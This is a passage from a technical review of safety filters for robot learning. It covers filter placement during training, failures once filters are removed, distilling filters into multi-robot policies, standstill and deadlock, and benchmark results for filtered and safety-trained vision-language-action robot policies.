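The researchers prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements. They expected aliasing to do more harm with the filter in the policy, where the slope is exactly zero. In the other arrangement, the slope depends on a learned critic, which is never perfect, and its errors may leave some slope by accident. They tested this on four simulated tasks with TD3, a learning algorithm whose policies pick one action in each state. The table gives the average return over seven training runs. All returns are negative, so closer to zero is better.

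| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Balance a quadcopter | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Steer around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Run a building's battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks. The usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the correction,

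$$w\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2.$$

With $w=1$, proposals of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 m/s now incur penalties of 0.04, 0.49 and 4.84, so training favors slower proposals. If the filter is in the environment, the designer subtracts this penalty from the reward. For a filter in the policy, the researchers tried adding the current penalty directly to the training loss, and also tried a second critic that predicts all future penalties. The second critic can teach the policy to avoid situations where it would need correcting later. It worked better than adding the current penalty on every task except steering around obstacles, where the best safe route runs along the edge of the safe set.

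With one of these remedies, a filter in the policy always did at least as well as a filter in the environment with a penalty. But training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long, because the computer had to differentiate through the filter's optimisation. The table also somewhat overstates how well the remedies work, since the researchers tried four penalty weights and it shows the best result for each task. A bad weight can make results much worse. With the filter in the environment, a weight of 2 cut corrections on the quadcopter from 194 to 46 per episode and improved its return, but it lowered the pendulum's return from −11.5 to −45.5 and made corrections more frequent in the obstacle task.

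Earlier flights with a real drone had shown that such a penalty can help. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, a small quadcopter followed a figure of eight that reached slightly beyond its permitted area, with a filter on during every flight. A policy trained without the filter scored 264 out of a possible 375, and one trained with the filter and a correction penalty scored 316. However, a policy trained without the filter but with an ordinary penalty for leaving the permitted area scored 312, so most of the gain was possible without a filter in training. The filter more clearly made training safer, reducing violations from 14% of steps to 6%.

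### Taking the filter away

In the navigation experiment by Yang and colleagues, a policy trained with a filter did worse without it than a policy trained with no added safety. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) had reported the same pattern with a simulated car on a road where pedestrians were standing. The table gives the share of 200 test drives in which the car hit a pedestrian.

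| Training | Filter on | Filter off | Filter off, pedestrians moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 0.5% | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 0% | 8.5% | 34% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 0% | 44% | 60% |

With the filter off, the car that had trained with it hit pedestrians about five times as often as the car that had learned from its own crashes. Ferlez and colleagues trained only one car of each kind, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of test drives. With the filter on, how a car had trained made little difference, even if it had trained without pedestrians.

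A heavy penalty on filter corrections can make a policy seem safe without the filter when it isn't. In simulated drone flights in *Safety Filtering While Training*, a policy trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 scored 214 out of 250 with the filter on and 31 with it off. With a weight of 10, the policy scored 211 either way. But the score measured only how closely the drone followed its path, and the drone still broke its safety limits when the filter was off.

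The most extreme result comes from robots sharing a space. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) simulated three round robots in a 10-metre arena with four obstacles. The robots started on a circle and each had to reach the opposite side, so they met in the middle. During training, a single filter corrected all their actions together. Policies trained with SAC and this filter still reached every goal after the filter was removed, but robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

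The researchers had a practical reason to remove the filter. It needs the position and proposed action of every robot, and it has a constraint for every pair of robots. With 20 robots, its calculation took 16.9 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control cycle, not counting the time to collect the data. A policy that runs separately on each robot took 0.6 milliseconds, whatever the size of the team.

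### Copying the filter into the policy

Action aliasing explains part of the 98.3%, because the critic overestimates the value of unsafe proposals that the filter always corrected. The filter also prevents nearly all near-collisions during training, so the policy has little data on the situations where correct actions matter most.

Gadipudi and colleagues treat the two problems separately. They address aliasing with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from actions that the robots executed. The critic never evaluates untried proposals, so it cannot overrate them. They address the missing practice by training the policy to imitate the filter in artificial states, so no robot has to enter a dangerous state. Each update uses 256 of these states. In 40% of them, robots are within 60 cm of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and heading towards it. The rest come from recorded training,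 and half of those are randomly shifted. In each state, a simple controller proposes an action that leads towards the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy trains to produce the corrected action.

Gadipudi and colleagues then left out one part at a time. They tested each version without the filter, both with the original three robots and with a team of 16.

| Learning from reward | Copying the filter | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
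|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| IQL | No | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC | Yes | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| IQL | Yes | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| None | Yes | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Changing the learning algorithm removed most of the collisions among three robots, which supports the aliasing explanation. But only copying made the policies safe in a crowd. The policies in the last row were trained without reward and were the safest with 16 robots, but they reached 93% of the goals, compared with more than 99% for the full method.

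### How far copying errors can lead

A copied policy makes errors, and Gadipudi and colleagues limit how much harm these can do. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the policy falls short of the barrier condition:

$$\nu = \max\{0,\ -k\,h-\dot h\}.$$

This shortfall acts like slack. If it never exceeds $\bar\nu$, then, as before, a robot that starts safe keeps $h \ge -\bar\nu/k$. Their filter used a gain of $k=3$ and a margin of 7.5 cm around obstacles. So if the policy drives the robot toward an obstacle at most 0.15 m/s too fast, the robot goes at most 5 cm into the margin and never touches the obstacle.

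Unlike the bound for copying a safe teacher, $T\eta$, this limit does not grow with the number of steps. The barrier condition draws a robot back to the safe set, so the effect of a mistake fades as long as the policy roughly follows the condition afterwards.

However, training makes $\nu$ small only on average over the artificial states. To say anything about real runs, the researchers need a *coverage assumption*: the robots must not enter any kind of situation more than $C$ times as often as the training included it. For robots that can change their velocity at once, the probability of hitting a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

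$$\frac{C\ \mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(k\rho)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the margin and the average is over the artificial states.

This bound is weak in practice. For a policy trained with five robots and four obstacles, the typical (root-mean-square) violation was 0.05 m/s. Even with $C=1$, the bound is $0.05^2/0.225^2$, or about 5% per step. At 20 steps per second, the bound for the whole run reaches 100% after one second. In tests, robots with this policy collided in only 0.7% of episodes. So the theorem doesn't certify the policy, but it identifies a useful quantity to reduce. Among 21 policies for this kind of robot, those that copied the filter more accurately tended to have fewer collisions (rank correlation 0.86).

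The theorem requires an extra allowance for robots that control their acceleration, and this allowance can use up nearly the whole margin. Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests for these robots.

### Where the collisions come back

Policies that sensed only what was within 2.5 or 3 metres had no collisions in 300 test episodes in each of six settings, though the true rate in any one setting could still be as high as 1%. Policies that received the whole scene collided in 7 to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles, because they cut through narrow gaps. With eight obstacles, such a policy collided in 98% of episodes, but this result comes from a single training run.

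Gadipudi and colleagues also tried the safety reward of Yang and colleagues, which had worked well for one robot and again led to few collisions in that setting. With four obstacles and three robots that sense locally and control their acceleration, collisions occurred in 44% of episodes and the robots reached only 11% of their goals. They reached few goals even with the filter on, probably because the reward penalises coming close to anything and every route through a crowd comes close to something. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Gadipudi and colleagues adapted the method to teams themselves and tuned it by trying three weights once each. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a safety reward tested on one robot will work in a crowd.

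Policies trained with three robots were then tested in larger teams without retraining. No collisions occurred with up to eight robots. With random starts and goals, the collision rate stayed below 1% up to 16 robots and reached 3.3% with 20. When all the robots had to cross in the middle, collisions appeared in teams of more than twelve. Larger teams produce crowded situations that were rare in training, and the coverage assumption fails in those situations.

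With 16 robots, reducing the weight on copying from 50 to 10 raised the collision rate from 7% to 36%. A designer who tested only three robots could easily miss this, because the same change let them reach 98% of their goals instead of 93%, still without a collision.

All these tests changed the number of robots or the layout, but kept the task the same. On an unseen task, the safe behavior the policy copied should carry over to the extent that the new task leads to states like the artificial ones. For a robot arm to whisk eggs safely, for example, the designer would have to include states that arise during whisking, even if nobody had planned for that task. A filter that stays on doesn't have this gap, because it calculates its correction for whatever state the robot is in.

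Gadipudi and colleagues also flew groups of three and five real drones without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the remaining flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and touched. The drones had followed their commands accurately, so the mistake came from the policy, and run-time filters are meant to catch mistakes of this kind.

### Rapid switching

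If the filter stays in place during use, it continues to conflict with the policy, and the robot may jitter at the edge of its safe set. For example, if the filter checks ten times a second and replaces any unsafe action with full reverse, the robot may change direction up to ten times a second without making progress.

*Safety Filtering While Training* measured this by how abruptly the drone's motor commands changed. In simulation, with the filter on during the test, the measure was 16.4 for a policy trained without a filter or penalty. It was 7.5 for a policy trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1, and 3.0 with a weight of 100. The heaviest penalty also reduced task performance, lowering the return from 214 to 202. The researchers also changed the filter to consider the policy's next two proposals instead of one, which reduced switching for every policy they tested. This change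 can be combined with the changes to training, and a designer can also use it without retraining the policy.

### Standstill

A filter can also bring a robot to a complete stop with nothing broken and no rule violated. Let $n$ be the direction pointing straight away from an obstacle. At the edge of the safe set, a barrier-function filter removes the part of the proposed velocity $v$ that points into the obstacle:

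$$v_{\text{executed}} = v - \min(0,\ n\cdot v)\,n.$$

If the goal lies exactly behind the obstacle, the proposed velocity points straight into the obstacle, and the filter removes all of it. The robot stands still, and since its state doesn't change, the policy proposes the same velocity again.

This need not be rare. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a charger 1 m behind the edge of a long table and reaches the edge 20 cm to one side of the point opposite the charger. The filter removes the part of its velocity that leads into the table, and the rest moves it along the edge to that point, where it stops. Robots that reach the edge anywhere nearby stop at the same point. At a round pillar, a robot with the same policy usually escapes, because any small sideways offset leads it around the pillar. A robot with a different policy can get stuck there too, for example if the policy corrects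 sideways errors much more strongly than it drives forward.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) tested simulated robots around a round obstacle. With the initial controller, robots from a range of starting positions stopped at the obstacle's edge. After the researchers trained the controller with the filter in place, every simulated robot reached the goal. One point where a robot could stand still probably remained, but it was unstable, so the slightest disturbance would move the robot away. For linear controllers, theory rules out a better result.

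This remedy changes the policy, and so does the more common one. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), which tested a barrier filter on walking robots, calls standstill a limitation of all filters that don't predict ahead. It says engineers typically address this by giving the controller a navigation layer that plans around places where the robot could get stuck. Gadipudi and colleagues used a very simple version, in which the controller whose proposals they filtered to make examples for copying also sidestepped clockwise near obstacles and other robots.

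Other remedies change the filter. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) combines barrier functions with a technique that bends the robot's motion around obstacles. It also warns that removing every standstill point is not enough, because a robot near a hollow, curved obstacle may circle endlessly without moving far enough away to escape. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses both endless loops and robots that drift away without limit. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes an earlier method in which neural networks predict how long a robot will be stuck, and the filter adjusts its gain to shorten that time.

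Robots can block one another even in an open space. Two robots that meet head-on, each with its goal behind the other, both stop at the minimum distance. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) shows that the constraints keeping each robot away from the others exactly offset its pull towards its goal. Deadlock therefore occurs at the edge of the safe set, where moving on would be unsafe. The paper provides a procedure, proven to work without a central controller, that gets the robots out of deadlock and safely to their goals. The procedure coordinates the robots, which a better barrier function or a better policy for a single robot would not do.

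### Overrides that lead into unfamiliar states

An override can take a policy that learned from demonstrations into states the demonstrations didn't include, just as a copying error can. Suppose every demonstration shows the kitchen arm moving 10 cm above the table. If the filter lifts the arm to 40 cm to clear a box, the policy then has to continue from a height it has never seen in an example. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such failures with a filtered general-purpose robot policy and proposes more training data from the states that overrides produce.

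That remedy changes the policy, but *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) changes the filter. The policy, a diffusion model, generates a short sequence of actions at a time. The filter calculates the path this sequence would follow and, if a collision is possible, brakes along the path instead of leaving it. The arm then moves more slowly than in the demonstrations but passes through the same positions, so the policy stays in situations like those it was trained on. Before each movement, the filter calculates every position that the arm and the people nearby could reach, which provides a formal safety guarantee. In simulation and in three tasks where a real robot worked with people, this method beat filters that push the robot off its path, including barrier functions, by up to 68% in task success.

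Braking on the path works well when the hazard goes away by itself, as a person's hand usually does. If someone leaves a box on the path, the arm will wait in front of it, and the standstill problem returns. Swerving is therefore better for fixed obstacles and braking for temporary ones, at least with a policy that can't recover from a detour.

An override can also lead the agent into a hazard left out of the failure set. The car filter of Ferlez and colleagues could only steer, and it protected only the pedestrians. After 6,000 training episodes, the car hit the kerb in 30% of episodes with the filter and 8% without it. The obvious remedy is to make the filter cover the kerb too, but a designer then has to check that the two rules are compatible.

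### No permitted action left

Conflicting constraints or weak motors can also leave the filter's optimisation without a solution. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* distinguishes this from standstill, where the solution is not to move.

Gadipudi and colleagues had to deal with weak motors. Their robots could accelerate or brake at up to 6 m/s² and drive at up to 2 m/s. Because the motors control acceleration, the barrier condition applies to the second derivative of the distance. With the filter's gains, a robot driving straight at a wall at speed $v$, with a distance $h$ left to its margin, must brake at

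$$6v - 8h$$

or harder (in metres and seconds). At 2 m/s and 0.5 m this comes to 8 m/s², which the motors can't deliver. Yet the robot is not doomed. With full braking it stops in about 0.33 m, well before the margin. A filter without a solution therefore doesn't always mean that a collision is inevitable. The barrier condition may simply have asked for a gentler approach, starting earlier.

The remedy was to add a heavily penalized slack variable to the filter, so that it brakes as hard as the motors allow and accepts any remaining violation. This works in the example above, but from 0.3 m the robot would go about 3 cm into its margin, and from much closer it would crash. *Safety Filtering While Training* also softened its constraints so that the filter always had a solution. The simulated drone then broke its limits in 0.22% of training steps and never in the tests.

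Slack can't stop a robot that is already moving too fast, so a careful designer also changes the policy to make such states rare. A correction penalty helps a little, because every hard stop lowers the policy's reward. Choi and colleagues went further by training drones to stay out of crowds.

### Objects the robot has to touch

A filter that keeps the kitchen arm 5 cm away from every object will also stop it 5 cm short of the cup it should pick up. Training the policy with the filter in place can't help, because the filter blocks every action that would complete the task. Hu and colleagues give this over-caution as one reason why engineers can't simply attach a standard filter to a general-purpose robot policy, though their main comparison doesn't include such a naive filter.

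Fixing this requires changing the filter so that it accounts for which object the arm may touch. In this system, a vision-language model uses the instruction to identify the object to avoid. The arm can then reach for the cup, but its safety depends on the model identifying the right object. If the model misses a glass next to the cup, the filter won't stop the arm from knocking it over.

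## Benchmark tests on general-purpose robot policies

A *vision-language-action model* is a multi-task robot policy that uses a large neural network to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Retraining such a model is expensive, so several research groups have added safety filters to models that are already trained. Others have trained safety into the model itself. These groups test mostly in simulators, where collisions do no damage and software can count them.

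### A barrier filter on SafeLIBERO

LIBERO is a standard collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with few objects in the arm's way. Hu and colleagues turned it into a safety test called SafeLIBERO by adding household objects to 16 of its tasks as obstacles. Each task has two levels. In Level I, the obstacle stands near the object the arm has to pick up, and in Level II it blocks the arm's path. Each of the resulting 32 scenarios has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

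In the AEGIS filter, a vision-language model names one obstacle to avoid, and a detector finds it in the camera image. Software then uses depth measurements to represent the obstacle as a cloud of points and fits the smallest ellipsoid around them. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. From then on, AEGIS applies a barrier condition to the distance between the two ellipsoids, which takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

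Hu and colleagues added AEGIS to π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The table gives the results of tests in which the arm could both move and rotate its gripper.

| Tasks | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
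| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

On the three sets of shorter tasks, the filter also raised task success, because collisions had often ruined the task. A toppled obstacle, for instance, can hide the object the arm needs to find. On the long tasks, success fell by 8 points, perhaps because a long task gives the filter more chances to push the arm into positions unfamiliar to the policy. But the filter doesn't always lower success on long tasks. When the arm could move its gripper without rotating it, the filter raised success on them from 35.8% to 43.8%.

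These figures count collisions and success separately, so a robot that knocks over a carton and then finishes its task still counts as successful. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) reran AEGIS on all 32 scenarios, using a different vision-language model to name the obstacle. They also found that about 69% of episodes were free of collisions. The share of episodes that were both collision-free and successful rose from 15% without the filter to 50% with it.

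### What the AEGIS guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided that the two ellipsoids enclose the gripper and the obstacle. This requires the vision-language model to identify the right object and the point cloud to cover all of it. To remove stray points, AEGIS discards the 20% farthest from the centre of the cloud. If the obstacle is a jug, those points may include its handle. The gripper could then hit the handle while the barrier function is still positive, even though the proof is correct.

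The guarantee also covers only one obstacle and only the gripper, so the forearm may still knock something over. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mostly to perception and occasionally to the unguarded parts of the arm. To measure the effect of both, Agarwal and Raghunathan extended AEGIS to guard the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, and also tested it with exact obstacle data from the simulator. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

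| Parts of the arm guarded | Obstacle located by camera | Exact obstacle data |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

Perfect perception lowered the collision rate by about 10 percentage points, and guarding more of the arm lowered it by 6 to 8. Even with both, one episode in seven had a collision. Some of these collisions may reflect the strict definition, which counts any episode in which the obstacle shifts by more than 1 mm in total along the three axes. The filter also leaves the elbow unguarded and predicts the forearm's movement only approximately. If the constraints are so hard to satisfy that its optimisation has no solution, it executes the policy's original action without protection.

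Guarding more of the arm mostly replaced collisions with unfinished tasks. The robot completed its task safely in 52% of episodes when the camera-based filter guarded only the gripper, and in 53% when it also guarded the wrist and forearm. The robot hit nothing but failed its task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter and in 22% with the five ellipsoids.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of the episode. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a level to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves for a second and a half and then stops. They compared their filter with one that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but, like AEGIS, never updated it. On average across the four sets of tasks, π0.5 hit something in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with the filter that never updates and 27% with their filter.

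The new filter tracks every object in the scene, so it must determine which one the arm may touch. Park and colleagues use the policy's own attention for this, because querying a vision-language model at every step would take too long. An *attention head* is a part of the network that gives different weights to different parts of its input, and one head in π0.5 usually gives the highest weight to the object the arm is about to reach. The filter exempts this object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it exempts none. Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond because the policy already computes it.

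This makes the filter less independent of the policy. In a separate analysis of 80 long episodes, the head gave the correct object less weight early in episodes where the policy later failed. So if the policy misinterprets an unseen task, the filter may exempt the wrong object or block the arm from the right one. Park and colleagues tested only LIBERO tasks, but even there the filter reduced success on long tasks at every level, for example from 63.5% to 45.5% with moving obstacles.

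Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter updates the obstacle's position from how its pixels shift between camera images. Over six test conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%, compared with 36% for AEGIS. The share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 29% to 50% with the filter and was 45% with AEGIS, but the difference between the two was not significant. In tests on a small real arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed its task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

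The filter still depends on a vision-language model to name the hazard at the start. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, the model gave the same plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. These errors hardly affect the average, but a robot that misidentifies a certain kind of glass every time will keep breaking it.

### A filter with a perfect simulator

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested how well a filter could work if its predictions were exact. The policies generate movements partly at random, so the same images and instruction can lead to different proposals. Every quarter of a second, the filter copies the simulator's state and tests the policy's proposed movement in the copy. If the movement would be unsafe, the filter tests 15 more proposals from the same policy and executes the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tests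 two fallbacks. Both lift the gripper by about 2 cm, and one also moves it away from the nearest object.

The safety rules mostly follow *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that measures the gap between success and safety in these models. An episode is unsafe if the robot moves an unrelated object by more than 5 mm, presses on anything with more than 200 newtons of force, collides with itself, or tilts a carried object too far.

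The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight tested combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The largest gain came on three household tasks, but the policy rarely succeeded at two of them with or without the filter. The results are easier to interpret on LIBERO-10, a set of long tasks, where the filter raised the share of safe episodes for π0.5 from 70.5% to 94.0%. The success rate fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62% to 81.5%. The filter changed the policy's movement in fewer than 5% of decisions.

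A real robot can't copy the state of the world, so Bolla also trained six safety critics to predict violations. A common measure of such critics is the AUROC, the probability that a critic gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen unsafe case than to a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The critics scored up to 0.864, but a critic that received only the state, and not the proposed movement, also scored 0.864. The measure therefore mostly reflected how well the critics recognised dangerous situations.

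A filter of this kind has to compare movements within one situation. When the gripper is next to a glass, the filter has to determine which of 16 similar movements will miss the glass, which it can't do just by recognizing that the situation is risky. On this test, the five critics that received the movement as input scored between 0.55 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. When the policy's own proposal was unsafe and at least one alternative was safe, the best critic picked a safe movement 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice.

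The critics had little chance to learn this skill. Of their 46,202 training decisions, only 1,641 included both safe and unsafe movements, and all came from one policy. More varied examples might help, so the result doesn't rule out learned critics in general. But it means a high AUROC over many situations is poor evidence that a critic can choose a safe action.

### Millimetres and centimetres

Bolla then gave the exact simulator object positions with a median error of 3.2 mm. This removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of shorter tasks, and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss comes from the 5 mm rule, because the filter can't register a new violation if the error makes an object appear to have moved more than 5 mm already. Without this effect, the losses were 39% and 21%.

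Position errors affected the choice of movement much more than the detection of danger. In recorded decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, the simulator still detected unsafe proposals with an AUROC of 0.95 when the median position error was 2.35 mm. But the filter picked a safe replacement only 61% of the time, down from 100% with exact positions.

A system with a small median error can also make large individual errors. One camera-based system located unrelated objects with a median error of 0.56 mm, but the safety gain was 6.5 points smaller than with random errors of about the same median. Its errors were more than 3 mm for one in ten unrelated objects, and often larger for the objects the robot was handling.

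Barrier filters tolerate much larger errors. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the centre of the obstacle's ellipsoid was typically about 2 cm off. When the ellipsoid was shifted by another 2.5 cm, the filter still achieved 92% of its original reduction in collisions. A barrier filter only has to keep the arm out of a roughly correct region, while Bolla's filter has to predict whether a particular movement will nudge an object.

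### The part played by fallbacks

In over 40% of the decisions where π0.5 proposed an unsafe movement, Bolla found no safe movement among 64 proposals. In such cases, a filter that can only choose among the policy's proposals has no safe option, even with perfect predictions.

Bolla therefore tested the two parts of the filter separately. Choosing among the policy's proposals without fallbacks gave a safety gain 5.8 points smaller than the full filter's on LIBERO-Spatial and 9.5 points smaller on LIBERO-10. Using only the fallbacks reduced the gain by just 0.8 and 3.5 points, differences that could be due to chance. For π0.5, most of the benefit came from checking whether lifting the gripper would be safer than the proposed movement. The drawback was a slightly larger drop in success on LIBERO-10, 7 points instead of 5.

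This is encouraging for engineers, because two simple lifts are easier to build than a good way of ranking 16 movements. But the filter still needed an exact prediction of what each lift would do. On Bolla's computer, it also took 5 to 8 seconds to handle an unsafe proposal, which is far too slow for a robot that needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

### Failures that are hard to describe as a distance

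A barrier filter needs a formula for danger, which is hard to write for a failure such as spilling the contents of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that learns from camera images. They trained a *world model*, a network that compresses images into lists of numbers, called latent states, and predicts how the robot's actions change them. They also trained a classifier on labelled images to recognize which latent states are failures. A reinforcement learning algorithm then solved the reachability equation inside the world model to produce a safety value and a fallback policy.

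They tested the filter on a real arm handling an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 demonstrations without a spill and 150 with one. The same filter then served three different controllers:

- When a human operator grabbed the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter took over and prevented a spill. It let the operator lift the bag by its open end without interfering.
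- A weak policy, trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out.
- A strong policy spilled a single sweet in 15 runs, both with and without the filter.

This supports one of the main arguments for filters. The filter didn't need retraining for a new controller, and it didn't hinder a controller that was already careful. It also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. But it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the network recognised the new bags as similar but could not predict how they would move. The tests with new bags replayed a single recorded movement, so they did not vary the task.

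In a simulated task, the arm had to pick up a block from between two others without toppling them. The policy had already trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, so this experiment combined learned safety with a filter. The policy succeeded safely in 64% of 50 runs without the filter and 80% with it. Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter whose critic estimated the probability of failure. The rate of safe success was 68% when this filter blocked actions with an estimated risk above 10%. When the limit was 5%, the policy left the task unfinished in 70% of runs and still failed in 22%.

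### Constrained training: SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained safety into the policy itself. They specified what counts as unsafe, searched for situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, and then used those situations in constrained training. Their test robot moves through simulated homes to reach places and fetch objects. Its behaviour counts as unsafe if, for example, it gets stuck in a corner, hits something that has left its field of view, or disturbs fragile or precariously placed objects.

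According to a summary of *SafeVLA*, the paper's method reduced the total cost of violations by 83.6% and raised task performance by 3.9%. *SafeVLA* also reports that the learned safety was robust outside the training distribution.

Tayal and Nambi got less favourable results when they trained SafeVLA themselves and changed the colours and lighting at test time. In the household navigation task, new colours raised its average cost per episode from 1.82 to 3.42 and lowered its success rate from 59% to 54%. Success in this test already required an episode without violations, so the extra cost probably arose mostly in episodes that would have failed anyway. Unlike the experiments by Slutzky and colleagues, these figures therefore don't show that skill carried over better than safety. The tests changed the robot's surroundings but not its tasks.

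### ShieldVLA's gate between reward and recovery

SafeVLA penalises unsafe behaviour with the same weight in every state, even where there is no danger. Tayal and Nambi's method, ShieldVLA, trains a safety critic with a reachability equation and uses the critic to choose the training objective. If the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training considers only the reward. Otherwise, training ignores the reward and shifts the action in the direction that raises the safety value. A robot arm would thus learn to move quickly in open space and to move away when it is close to a glass. After training, the designer removes the critic and deploys the policy alone.

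The critic needs a danger rating for each camera image, and rating the images by hand would take too long. For a wheeled robot, a vision-language model answers five questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room is left to manoeuvre. Software then calibrates the answers against a single label for each episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

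Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated environments. They also report results for VisionCBF, an earlier method that they describe as a run-time filter on a fixed policy. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode.

| Environment | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car viewed from above | 22%, cost 2.7 | 18%, cost 1.3 | 32%, cost 1.3 |
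| Wheeled robot | 34%, cost 14.6 | 38%, cost 12.1 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Household robot, navigation | 59%, cost 1.8 | 24%, cost 1.2 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Household robot, fetching | 34%, cost 9.0 | 18%, cost 6.3 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past a post | 34%, cost 13.4 | 29%, cost 6.8 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduced cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA, but the figures in the table give about 47%. The higher number is correct only if ShieldVLA's cost for the car was zero, as one passage in the paper states, rather than 1.3. With either value, ShieldVLA had a lower cost and a higher success rate than SafeVLA in every environment.

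The filter had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five environments, but a lower success rate in four of them. In household navigation, it succeeded about half as often as a policy with no safety method, which reached 45%. ShieldVLA had a higher success rate than the filter in every environment and a clearly lower cost in three. These results favour learned safety, but Tayal and Nambi don't describe how they set up the filter, and a badly tuned filter can easily block too much. They also didn't test the filter with changed colours and lighting, where a comparison would be more informative.

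Another experiment separates the effect of the gate from that of the critic. On the wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but used it as an ordinary penalty in every state. The cost was 7.8, much closer to ShieldVLA's 6.9 than to SafeVLA's 14.6, but the success rate was only 33%. So the better critic seems to account for most of the reduction in cost, and the gate for most of the gain in success.

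ShieldVLA also coped better with new colours and lighting. In household navigation, its cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77 when both changed. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more cautious under unfamiliar conditions, so the gate steers the policy away from danger earlier. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also say the gate works only during training.

More varied training data is another possible remedy. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark with automatically generated scenes, found that more varied data made policies safer but didn't close the gap between doing tasks reliably and obeying strict safety rules. Its training data contained only safe demonstrations, so the policies had no examples of what to avoid.

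### Filter and training from the same starting point

*SafeDojo* comes closer to a fair comparison. The study started from one vision-language-action model, OpenVLA-OFT, which had already been trained on collision-free demonstrations from SafeLIBERO. It then compared AEGIS, SafeVLA, its own method and several others. SafeDojo's method trains the policy in predicted videos, so the robot can practise without hitting real objects. For each situation, the method tries 16 sequences of movements, estimates the probability of contact at every step, and keeps the average probability over the riskiest steps below a limit.

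All the reinforcement learning took place on Level I, where the obstacle was near the target object. On that level, SafeDojo's share of safe and successful episodes averaged 8.25 points higher than the best alternative's, so it beat both AEGIS and SafeVLA by at least that much. On Level II, where the obstacle was elsewhere, the researchers describe SafeDojo only as competitive with the best method trained without a world model. At least some of its lead therefore seems to depend on familiar obstacle positions.

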